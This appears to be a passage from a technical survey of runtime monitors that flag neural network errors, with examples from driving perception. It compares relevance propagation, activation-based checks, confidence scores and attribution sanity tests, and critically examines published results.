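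AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by splitting the relevance of such a product equally between the two factors. It approximates other non-linear steps with simple linear ones near the current input. According to *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance between layers, but its scores are more faithful to the network than those of competing methods. A single backward pass gives the relevance of the inputs and the hidden states, so the computation required would not rule out using it in operation.

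Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to study 926 failures of small language models in following instructions, mathematics, programming and longer tasks as a digital assistant. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. They looked for the first token at which an answer went wrong and explained the difference between its raw score and that of a better token:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(better token).

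Positive relevance meant that an input word favoured the wrong token over the better one, and negative relevance meant the reverse. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. In the smallest model, which wrote a comma, the word "commas" had no negative relevance. In a larger model, its relevance was clearly negative.

In most of the non-mathematical failures the researchers analysed, the relevance of the input words alone showed a recognisable pattern, most commonly too little weight on relevant words. Models that gave too much weight to irrelevant words often also gave too little to relevant ones. A substantial share of the mathematical failures showed no clear pattern, even when the researchers traced relevance through the hidden layers. In one of these, a model had to continue a rounded value for a power of 1.0175 and chose the digit 0 over 1. Relevance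 summed over whole hidden states could not explain the choice.

This method diagnoses known failures and would be hard to turn into a monitor, because it needs both the wrong token and a better one. To find them, Tan and colleagues had four language models propose the point of failure and people confirm it. They kept only cases in which the better token led to a correct answer. About a fifth of the failures passed these tests. A monitor in operation could compare the two most probable tokens instead, but it would not identify which was right.

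The study also has no false alarm rate, because the researchers selected cases that had already gone wrong. People who know an answer is wrong may find a plausible cause among the highlighted words, but they might find one just as easily in a correct answer. Comparing model sizes offers a partial control. When larger models corrected a mistake, the relevance of the instructions, the task and the text written so far all became negative. But relevance scores are meant to account for the difference Δℓ, which also becomes negative when a model prefers the better token, so some of this shift follows from the arithmetic.

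Masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough, on average, to stop the model from choosing the wrong token, a result that could be useful for a future check. Attribution-based confidence measures this kind of fragility. To use it on language models, engineers would have to show that the same masking changes correct answers less often than wrong ones. That could be difficult, because a correct answer may also depend on a single word, such as "commas" in the request for a travel plan.

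## Checks built on activations and confidence, and how the methods compare

Computing layer-wise relevance requires a backward pass through the network for every image the van checks. The activations need no extra computation because the network already calculates them to produce its answer. Several checks compare these activations with a record from training, and others use only the output probabilities.

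### Stored on-off patterns

The simplest record of a layer notes only which neurons are active. After ReLU, each neuron is either off, at zero, or on, with a positive value. Four neurons with activations of 2.1, 0, 0.4 and 0 give the pattern 1010. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build a monitor from such patterns:

1. They run the training images through the finished network again and record the pattern in a layer close to the output. Each class gets its own set of patterns, taken only from images that the network classified correctly.
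2. They add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons. With γ = 1, the pattern 1010 brings in 0010, 1110, 1000 and 1011.
3. In operation, the monitor looks for the new image's pattern in the set for the predicted class. If the pattern is missing, it raises an alarm.

The choice of γ matters a great deal. In a layer of 40 neurons with γ = 2, one stored pattern covers 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns. The table shows results for a network that misread 1.19% of handwritten digits. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

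| γ | Outputs flagged | Alarms that were true | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues draw attention to the last row, where the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4% of images and almost a third of its alarms are correct. But at that setting it misses about five errors in six. They ran a second test on German traffic signs with a monitor for the stop sign only. At γ = 3 it flagged 4.58% of images, and 54.5% of those were misclassified. They give the network's error rate only for all 43 kinds of sign together, so the monitor's detection rate for stop signs is unknown.

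They also argue that such a monitor would be easier to certify than a statistical one, because an alarm proves that the pattern was missing from the stored set. That is true, but a missing pattern doesn't prove that the output is wrong. On the digits, more than two thirds of the alarms at γ = 2 still concerned correct outputs.

### Boxes around the activations

An on-off pattern treats an activation of 0.1 the same as an activation of 10. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) instead record the lowest and highest activation of every neuron in a layer for each class, and these intervals together form a box. The monitor accepts an output if the new activations lie inside a box for the predicted class.

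In a worked example from Henzinger and colleagues, a layer has two neurons, and the training examples of one class produce the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. A new input with activations (0.45, 0.30) falls outside the box, so the monitor rejects the output. The monitor would accept (0.52, 0.45), although no training example combined such a high first value with such a low second one. To reduce the empty space inside the boxes, they first divide each class into clusters of similar activations and then draw a box around each cluster.

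Boxes take little time and memory, since each needs only two numbers per neuron. On the digits, the box monitor covered four layers and took about 2 seconds for 10,000 images. The on-off monitor took 17 seconds with one layer and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

Henzinger and colleagues designed their box monitor to recognise unfamiliar classes. They trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and tested whether the monitor rejected images from the others. They describe finding wrong answers on familiar inputs as a separate, complementary task. If the network labels a cyclist at dusk "pedestrian" and the activations fall inside the pedestrian box, the monitor will accept the label. The boxes also need many training examples. The traffic-sign data had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to stabilise, so the researchers had to enlarge the boxes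 by 10%.

In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021), Wu, Falcone and Bensalem add a second set of boxes around the activations that accompanied wrong outputs. The monitor accepts an output if its activations lie only in the boxes for correct outputs, marks it uncertain if they lie in both kinds, and otherwise rejects it. The second set brings the method closer to finding errors, and a large overlap between the two sets shows engineers that the layer does not separate correct outputs from wrong ones. But building the second set requires errors, and an accurate network makes few on its training data. The CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images would supply about 13 errors per class.

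A third variant, *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025), groups the activations in each layer and describes an image by the sequence of groups it passes through, such as 2 → 5 → 1. An image with a rare path counts as unfamiliar. One experiment in the paper shows a weakness of any such comparison. A network was trained on photographs in which most cats had a red patch and most dogs a blue one. It classified 96.5% of test images correctly when the patches followed this pattern, and 54% when the colours were random. One common path contained 4,526 dogs and 52 cats, and all but two of these images had a blue patch. At least 50 cats with a blue patch therefore took a path typical of dogs, and a monitor that looks for rare paths would not flag them.

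### SelfChecker's vote among layers

A network sometimes has the right answer in its middle layers and loses it before the end. SelfChecker, which Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, looks for such disagreements. For every layer and class, it estimates how densely the training examples fill each region of possible activations. In one dimension, with m examples x₁ … xₘ, the estimate is

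f(x) = (1 / mh) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h),

where K is a bell curve and h sets its width. Suppose a neuron had activations of 1 and 2 for two cyclists and 4 and 5 for two pedestrians. At a new value of 2.5, with h = 1, the density is about 0.24 for cyclists and 0.07 for pedestrians, so this layer's vote goes to "cyclist".

Not every layer is useful, so SelfChecker uses validation data to choose the combination of layers that gives the best alarms for each predicted class. In operation, it raises an alarm if most of the chosen layers point to a class other than the network's answer, and it can then propose that class as a correction. In one of the paper's examples, a network classified a handwritten 6 as a 1, while its three layers indicated 1, 6 and 6.

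Xiao and colleagues measured SelfChecker's detection rate of 60.56% and false alarm rate of 2.04%, quoted earlier, in tests on four image datasets and three network designs. They reject softmax confidence as a check because 63% of one network's mistakes on CIFAR-10 had a confidence above 80%. A softmax threshold could still help to identify mistakes, however, because correct outputs tend to have even higher confidence. The three methods they compared with SelfChecker did not include a plain softmax threshold.

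Agreement between layers is also weak evidence that an output is correct, because each layer depends on the output of the layer before it. If an early layer loses the outline of a cyclist at dusk, the later layers can't recover it, and they may all point to the same wrong class.

### Mined rules and preconditions

Prophecy, a tool described by Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, looks for rules of the form

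σ(x) ⇒ P(f(x)),

where σ is a condition on the inner neurons and P is a property of the output. For the van, a rule might be that the answer is "cyclist" whenever neuron 12 exceeds 0.7 and neuron 31 is off. Engineers can try to prove such a rule for all inputs, which is a stronger result than any test. Even a proven rule, though, establishes only what the network will answer, and the road may hold no cyclist.

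Pinconschi and colleagues adapted the tool to look for errors. It learned a decision tree for each layer from examples of correct and incorrect outputs. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on neuron values, meant to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. The layers then vote, and a tie counts as uncertain.

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) introduces DeepInfer, which works backwards from the output. It borrows the idea of a weakest precondition from the verification of ordinary programs, which is the least demanding condition on the input that guarantees a required result. If a layer calculates y = 2x + 1 and y must be at least 5, then x must be at least 2. Repeating this step for each layer gives a condition on every input feature. DeepInfer counts how often validation data violate these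 conditions, sets thresholds from the counts, and uses the thresholds to classify each new output as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

A real layer mixes many inputs, and its calculation usually can't be undone exactly. For example, the requirement x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 has infinitely many solutions. DeepInfer handles such equations with least squares, which here sets both inputs to 0.5. A monitor that required each input to be at least 0.5 would reject (1, 0), which meets the original requirement. DeepInfer's conditions are therefore approximate, and its results need testing like those of any other monitor.

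Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 29 networks that make predictions from tables of numbers, such as bank customer or diabetes patient records. For the more accurate networks, they report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker. Recall is the share of positive cases that a method finds, precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. These scores depend on which outputs count as positive. If correct outputs do, a check that accepts every output of a network with 77% accuracy has a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.87, even though it detects no errors.

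### The 2024 replication

Pinconschi and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to compare the tools. SelfChecker treated wrong outputs as positives. DeepInfer reported using the same measures, but in its published counts, correct outputs seemed to be the positives.

Running the tools was also difficult. DeepInfer's results matched the published ones on the diabetes and house-price data but not on the two banking datasets. Some scripts read values from stored files, and others were missing a branch of the code. SelfChecker's published package contained only one network, for CIFAR-10, and its results matched, with 64.0% of errors detected and 3.0% false alarms. Neither tool worked on the other's kind of data until Pinconschi and colleagues changed the code. To use DeepInfer on images, they had to place its conditions on an inner layer instead of the input.

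For the comparison they chose the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With TP and FN for the wrong outputs that a check flags and accepts, and FP and TN for the correct ones, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect check gets 1 and random flagging gets about 0.

| | DeepInfer | SelfChecker | Prophecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average MCC, networks for tabular data | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
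| MCC, CIFAR-10 network | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Detection rate, CIFAR-10 | 89% | 64% | 5% |
| False alarm rate, CIFAR-10 | 27% | 3% | 2% |
| Time to check the CIFAR-10 test images | 29 s | 1,353 s | 26 s |

Pinconschi and colleagues concluded that DeepInfer generally performed best. Prophecy's result on images improved to 0.50 when they trained it on equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs. Some of the monitors included in the averages were useless, because DeepInfer accepted every output of three of the networks for tabular data and SelfChecker flagged every output of another.

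A more basic reason to doubt the ranking is that the published counts are inconsistent. The CIFAR-10 network made 1,955 errors on the 10,000 test images, so each tool's flagged and accepted errors should total 1,955. They total 4,401 in DeepInfer's results and 1,860 in Prophecy's. One of the bank networks made 202 errors, but the results for the three tools imply 648, 538 and 232. The study counts "uncertain" verdicts as alarms, which doesn't explain the mismatch because it can't change how many errors a network made. DeepInfer's 89% and 27% therefore can't be its detection and false alarm rates for this network's errors, and most of the averages are doubtful for the same reason.

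SelfChecker's figures on images are consistent with each other and close to those originally reported. About 84% of its alarms were true, but this is largely because the network was wrong on almost a fifth of the images. The MCC also depends on the error rate. The example check from earlier, with 60% detection and 2% false alarms, has an MCC of 0.13 when 100 of 100,000 outputs are wrong and 0.59 when 5,000 are. Differences in MCC across networks may therefore reflect the networks' error rates more than the quality of the checks.

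SelfChecker could be too slow for the van in any case. It took about 140 milliseconds per image in the replication, but a camera that delivers ten images a second leaves 100 milliseconds for each. Xiao and colleagues measured an overhead of 35 milliseconds, so the hardware and the code greatly affect its speed.

### Ensembles and dropout

Copies of a network trained from different random seeds can have the same test score and still respond differently to altered images. An ensemble makes use of this. Engineers train several copies, average their probabilities, and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. With M copies, a common measure of disagreement is

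H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), where H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c.

Here pₘ holds the class probabilities from copy m, and p̄ is the average of pₘ over the copies. The entropy H is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely.

Suppose two copies each give a figure at the roadside a probability of 0.5 for pedestrian and 0.5 for cyclist. Their disagreement is zero because both outputs show the same ambiguity. If one copy instead gives pedestrian a probability of 1 and the other gives cyclist a probability of 1, the average is still 0.5 for each class, but the disagreement is ln 2, or about 0.69. The second case suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such an image, and more examples might help.

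Five copies need five times the computation. Monte Carlo dropout saves training and storage by using only one network, but it still classifies each image many times, switching off a different random selection of neurons each time to see how much the answer varies. Both methods can also miss errors caused by gaps in the training data. If the training images contained no cyclists at dusk, all the copies or repeated runs may give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

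*Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) compares dropout with other scores on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and 14 networks. It ranks the outputs by each score and measures the area under a curve of accuracy against rank, so a higher number means the score puts more correct outputs at the top. The table shows five of the networks, from least to most accurate.

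| Score | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet | Vision transformer | MaxViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 79.0 | 81.6 | 91.5 | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| Margin over the second class | 83.9 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 62.9 | 66.4 | 81.8 | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| ODIN (unfamiliar inputs) | 81.6 | 84.1 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 47.6 |
| GradTrust | 91.8 | 92.2 | 93.6 | 87.8 | 90.2 |

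Softmax confidence beat dropout on all 14 networks, though by less than two points on some of the newer ones. The margin score, which takes just as little compute, beat softmax confidence on 13. ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, did fairly well on the older networks and badly on several newer ones.

GradTrust, Prabhushankar and AlRegib's own method, had the best numbers overall. It calculates how much the last layer's weights would have to change if the answer were one of the other likely classes. It treats a large change for one alternative, compared with the rest, as a reason to trust the answer. Some of the figures need checking. GradTrust scored 92.1 on AlexNet, which classifies about 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the curve shows the accuracy of all outputs accepted so far, even a perfect ranking would score only 88.8, which is 100 × (a − a ln a) with a = 0.565,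 so either the curve shows something else or the score is wrong. The dropout result seems safer because it is in the same direction on every network.

It also fits the comparisons by Jaeger and colleagues and by Hofman and colleagues described earlier, in which simple methods performed well compared with more elaborate ones. An engineer with limited computing power has little reason to start with anything other than a simple method.

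The choice of summary measure can also affect such rankings. The risk-coverage curve that Jaeger and colleagues recommended divides the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted outputs, so a very confident mistake counts heavily. If one of ten outputs is wrong and it has the highest confidence, the average risk over all ten cut-offs is 0.29. If it has the second highest, the average is 0.19. Moving it from ninth to tenth place lowers the average only from 0.02 to 0.01. In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed dividing by the total number of outputs instead. Moving the mistake down one place then always lowers the average by 0.01, and a few confident mistakes, some of which may be labelling errors, can no longer determine which method ranks first.

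### Missed objects

Every check so far starts from an output, and the van's classifier always gives one because it must choose one of its four classes. Driving systems also use detectors, which draw a box around each object and give it a class and a confidence. If a detector misses a pedestrian, it draws no box, so there is no confidence to compare with a threshold and no class score from which LRP could start. An empty result looks the same whether the road is clear or the detector has failed.

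Engineers could check the places where the detector found nothing, but this could raise many false alarms. YOLOv8, a common detector, uses 8,400 positions per image, in grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20. A check that wrongly flagged one position in 1,000 would raise about eight false alarms per image. Comparing successive images can reveal a missed pedestrian only if the detector found that pedestrian in an earlier image.

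Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, judge the image as a whole. They call an image unsafe if the detector missed at least one person in it. A person counts as found if a predicted box matches the true one closely enough, meaning that the area shared by both boxes is at least half of the area they cover together. The check then brings in a second network, DINO, a foundation model that learned general visual features from unlabelled images:

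1. YOLOv8 processes the image, and the check reads its inner features at three scales, for small, medium and large objects.
2. DINO processes the same image and summarises it in 768 numbers.
3. A trained component reduces each network's features to a vector of 64 numbers and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A small angle means that the image is probably safe.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained this component on photographs labelled safe or unsafe, and left both large networks unchanged. They set the threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary validation images, then kept it for all the tests. The table shows the share of people the detector found in the images each check accepted. For the unfamiliarity checks, it gives the best of four results.

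| Test images | No check | Knowledge-guided check | Best unfamiliarity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 15.4% |
| Average of six unusual kinds | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

On ordinary photographs, the check cut the share of people missed from 35.7% to 15.5%. This is the most direct evidence so far that a monitor can find missed pedestrians. The van would still miss far too many people, and the benefit in bad weather was much smaller. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for new kinds of images as well, but the paper's results for those images average 34.2%.

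Part of the gain might come from rejecting crowded scenes. The test photographs contain four people on average, and the detector is more likely to miss someone when there are more people. A classifier that used only DINO's features, with the same labels, reached 69.1%, so information about crowding in those features does not explain the whole result. The angle itself contributes little, since an ordinary classifier in its place reached 83.7%. The published comparisons do not include a classifier trained on the detector's features alone, which would show how much the foundation model adds.

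Zimmermann and colleagues chose the angle partly because they wanted the check to raise an alarm by default. The cosine between two random vectors of 64 numbers is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125, so it would almost never exceed their threshold of 0.843 by chance. But unfamiliar images do not produce random vectors. In the cartoons that the check accepted, the detector missed about 81% of the people.

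The check also has to run a second large network on every image. Zimmermann and colleagues expect this to add significant overhead but leave measuring it to later work. They suggest checking only some of the frames, but then the check would not protect a pedestrian who steps out between two checks.

### Errors or unfamiliar inputs as the target

Guérin and colleagues used their simulated perfect detector to argue that a monitor should look for the network's errors instead of unfamiliar inputs. The results on missed people support this argument. On ordinary photographs, three unfamiliarity checks had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.54 for recognising unsafe images, hardly better than chance, while the knowledge-guided check had 0.93. The comparison is not quite fair because only the knowledge-guided check learned from examples of failures, but it shows that a detector can miss people in images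 that look entirely familiar.

Unfamiliarity becomes more informative when the images change. On the six unusual kinds of images, the same three checks averaged between 0.52 and 0.69, and the best unfamiliarity check beat the knowledge-guided one on sketches and handmade objects. A monitor that learns from errors has only the errors in its own data to learn from, so its score may be as unreliable as the network's answer when an input is unlike any of them. Unfamiliarity checks don't need examples of failure.

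Softmax confidence can fail in the same situation. When Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing and showed it a fourth, it tended to assign the new items to one or two of the known classes with almost complete certainty. If a mattress lies on the road, the van's network might therefore output "clear road" with high confidence.

This is a reason to run both kinds of check, but a system that refuses an output whenever either check flags it will refuse at least as many correct outputs as either check would alone. Henzinger and colleagues tried several ways of combining their boxes with a softmax threshold and found none that was clearly better. An unfamiliarity check is worth adding to the van only if it catches errors that the other check misses and the fallback can handle the extra refusals.

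## Tests of whether relevance scores can be trusted

The relevance checks described earlier depend on LRP correctly showing how the network reached its output, a property researchers call faithfulness. They have tested many attribution methods for it, and some popular LRP rules did badly. The van's engineers also need to know whether relevance scores separate right outputs from wrong ones, which faithfulness doesn't guarantee.

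### Faithful explanations and useful scores

Relevance scores can correctly explain a wrong output. The roadside bin with LRP relevances like a pedestrian's is one example, and the same thing can happen in a linear classifier, where nobody disputes how the score arises. Suppose the score for "cyclist" is the strength of any wheels in the image plus the strength of a leaning posture. These could be 3 and 2 for both a cyclist and a parent leaning over a pram. The relevances of 3 and 2 are exactly right in both cases, but the label "cyclist" is wrong for the parent.

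An unfaithful score, however, could still correlate with errors. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using the van's network, but if fog both blurs edges and causes mistakes, a faint edge map will be a warning sign. The runway monitor of Dario and colleagues, which measures edges and brightness, works this way. A relevance score that mostly reflected edges might do equally well in fog, but it would use more computation than necessary to measure image quality, and there would be little reason to expect it to catch mistakes on clear images.

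Faithfulness still matters, because the case for using relevance instead of simple image statistics is that it adds information about the network's decision.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether an attribution map depends on what the network has learned. The model test replaces trained weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time, and recomputes the map. This makes the network's answers worthless, so the map should change. The data test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

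The plain gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero at every ReLU, gave almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed a bug in the code that had exaggerated this result for the early layers. But in their own tests, guided backpropagation was still insensitive to the last layer.

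The result for the gradient multiplied by the input is more relevant here, because in simple ReLU networks this method gives the same scores as the basic LRP rule. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, and the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. The sizes of the values stayed correlated with those in the original map, but when signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A person looking at the outline could therefore mistake a broken network for a working one, while a program that reads signed values could detect the change.

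### How backward rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues applied these tests to LRP and found a mathematical reason for the failures. At each layer, a backward rule multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix of shares. The positive-only rule uses no negative shares, so each step mixes the scores.

For example, suppose every layer has two neurons. In each layer, the first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second neuron passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. The table shows how the relevance is split at each layer when it starts entirely on "pedestrian" or entirely on "cyclist".

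| Layers passed | Starting from "pedestrian" | Starting from "cyclist" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

Each step reduces the difference to 30% of what it was. After five layers, the relevance is practically the same for both classes.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The proof requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles.

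Negative shares can preserve the differences between classes. If one neuron passes on shares of 2 and −1, and another passes on −1 and 2, each neuron's shares still add up to 1, but a single step turns (1, 0) into (2, −1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 2), which triples the difference between them. This also magnifies small fluctuations, so the maps become noisy.

Because a theorem about infinitely many layers doesn't show what happens in a network with sixteen, Sixt and colleagues ran experiments on three networks using 200 images. They compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The rules that lose information about the class scored very close to 1, and the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On one photograph, the positive-only rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King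 Charles spaniel". The researchers also started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured how closely the results aligned.

| LRP rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic | Keeps the class |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Loses less on VGG-16 but a considerable amount on ResNet-50 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Loses the class |
| Positive-only | Loses the class, even in a network with six layers |
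| Basic near the output, alpha-beta or positive-only in convolutional layers | On VGG-16, the class changes only the strength of broad regions; on ResNet-50, the problem remains |

By the same reasoning, relevance scores from the epsilon rule should retain information about the class when ε is small, and those from the gamma rule should lose it when γ is large.

The effect on a check depends on how far back the relevance travels. Aketi and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2, but propagated relevance only to layers fairly close to the output, so they probably lost less information. The criticism may also explain why the epsilon rule worked better for Dreyer and colleagues alone than combined with the positive-only rule. Clear heatmaps seem to be a poor guide to choosing a rule for a monitor.

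### The reply to the randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped to introduce LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that the model test has faults. They do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change in this test.

One reason is that noise gets an excellent score. The SSIM of two maps A and B contains the factor

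(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that ignored the network and printed noise would pass. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are themselves quite noisy, which may explain part of their good results.

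Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the upper layers changes less than one might expect. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, no upper layer can make it relevant. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Their theorem covers two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations ten times as strong as the other's. When the strong group makes a positive contribution to a randomly weighted neuron, the weak group's contribution is larger only about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When they randomised one such layer, the scores of the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

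One test of faithfulness is to change the image. The test replaces the 30 regions with the highest attribution, one after another, with blurred copies and records how quickly the network's score falls. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did substantially better than the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input and integrated gradients.

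These objections weaken the rankings but not the comparison between classes. That experiment leaves the network intact, and noise can't explain why the maps for different classes are too similar. Both sets of results can be right, because most ImageNet photographs have one main object. A map of whatever the network responds to will highlight that object, even if the map would be the same for any other class. The van's camera often captures a pedestrian and a cyclist together, so a map that doesn't depend on the class is a bigger problem there.

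The outcome of the model test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed.

Researchers still use the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both versions to object detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports a low similarity after randomisation and presents this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the network sees. If Binder and colleagues are right, low similarity shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

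### What attribution can't establish about behaviour

People usually read a heatmap to infer how a network would behave, such as whether the van's network would still recognise a pedestrian if a bright patch were darker. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large family of methods can't support such conclusions in general. These methods are complete, meaning their attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output on a chosen baseline, such as a black image. They are also linear, so if the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method from game theory.

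With one feature and a baseline of 0, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(0). Consider three functions at x = 1:

- f₁(x) = x.
- f₂(x) = 4x up to x = 0.5, and 3 − 2x after that.
- f₃(x) = 2x up to x = 0.5, and 1 after that.

Each function is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so its attribution is 1. But a slight increase in x raises f₁, lowers f₂ and leaves f₃ unchanged.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two such behaviours. Its sensitivity and specificity are its chances of being right about each behaviour, for the least favourable network. They prove that

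specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem has two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range in question. The possible networks must also include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere, a condition that ReLU networks of moderate size meet.

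The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions might still be informative for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. They checked how well attributions predicted the direction of a feature's effect and whether that effect was notable. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing. The gradient and other local methods were sometimes better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so the results may not apply to larger regions.

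In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the theorem shows that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a narrower result. They also show that the plain gradient reveals whether a feature matters for sufficiently small changes.

The theorem doesn't automatically cover LRP, which has no baseline and depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. The same ambiguity can still arise. A network can compute f₂ with two hidden units, h₁ = x and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the output 4h₁ − 6h₂. At x = 1, the hidden units have relevances of 4 and −3. If both units pass all their relevance to x, x gets 1, the same as in f₁, although increasing x would lower the output. If the constant −0.5 receives a share of h₂'s relevance, x gets 4 − 6 = −2, which has the right sign. A heatmap does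 not show which convention the software uses.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the network again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the horse tag onto a Ferrari.

### Suppressor variables

Even a correct account of what the network used can point to something unrelated to the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a small example that translates easily to the van. A sensor measures x₁ = z + η at the roadside, where z is 1 if a pedestrian is there and −1 if not, and η is glare. A patch of sky gives x₂ = η, which is only the glare. The sky contains no information about pedestrians, but subtracting it removes the glare:

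x₁ − x₂ = z + η − η = z.

The classifier is always right, but it needs the sky to be so, which makes the sky a suppressor variable. With a pedestrian present and glare of 0.5, the basic LRP rule gives the roadside a relevance of 1.5 and the sky −0.5. With glare of 3, the relevances are 4 and −3. A monitor that had learned typical relevances in mild glare would flag the second image, although the classifier's answer is equally correct.

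In a more general version, both features contain random noise with correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best classifier gives the second feature the weight −αcs₁/s₂, where α is a scaling factor. This weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. Wilming and colleagues also derive the result of pixel flipping, a standard faithfulness test that removes a feature and measures how much performance drops. Pixel flipping assigns the second feature an importance of α²c²s₁², so the test confirms the importance of a feature that is unrelated to the label.

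The disagreement is about what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues require an important feature to be statistically associated with the label. By that standard, relevance on the sky is a mistake, but it is correct if "important" means that the network used the feature. Unlike the sky, the tag on the horse photographs was associated with horses. LRP can highlight both kinds of feature and does not distinguish between them.

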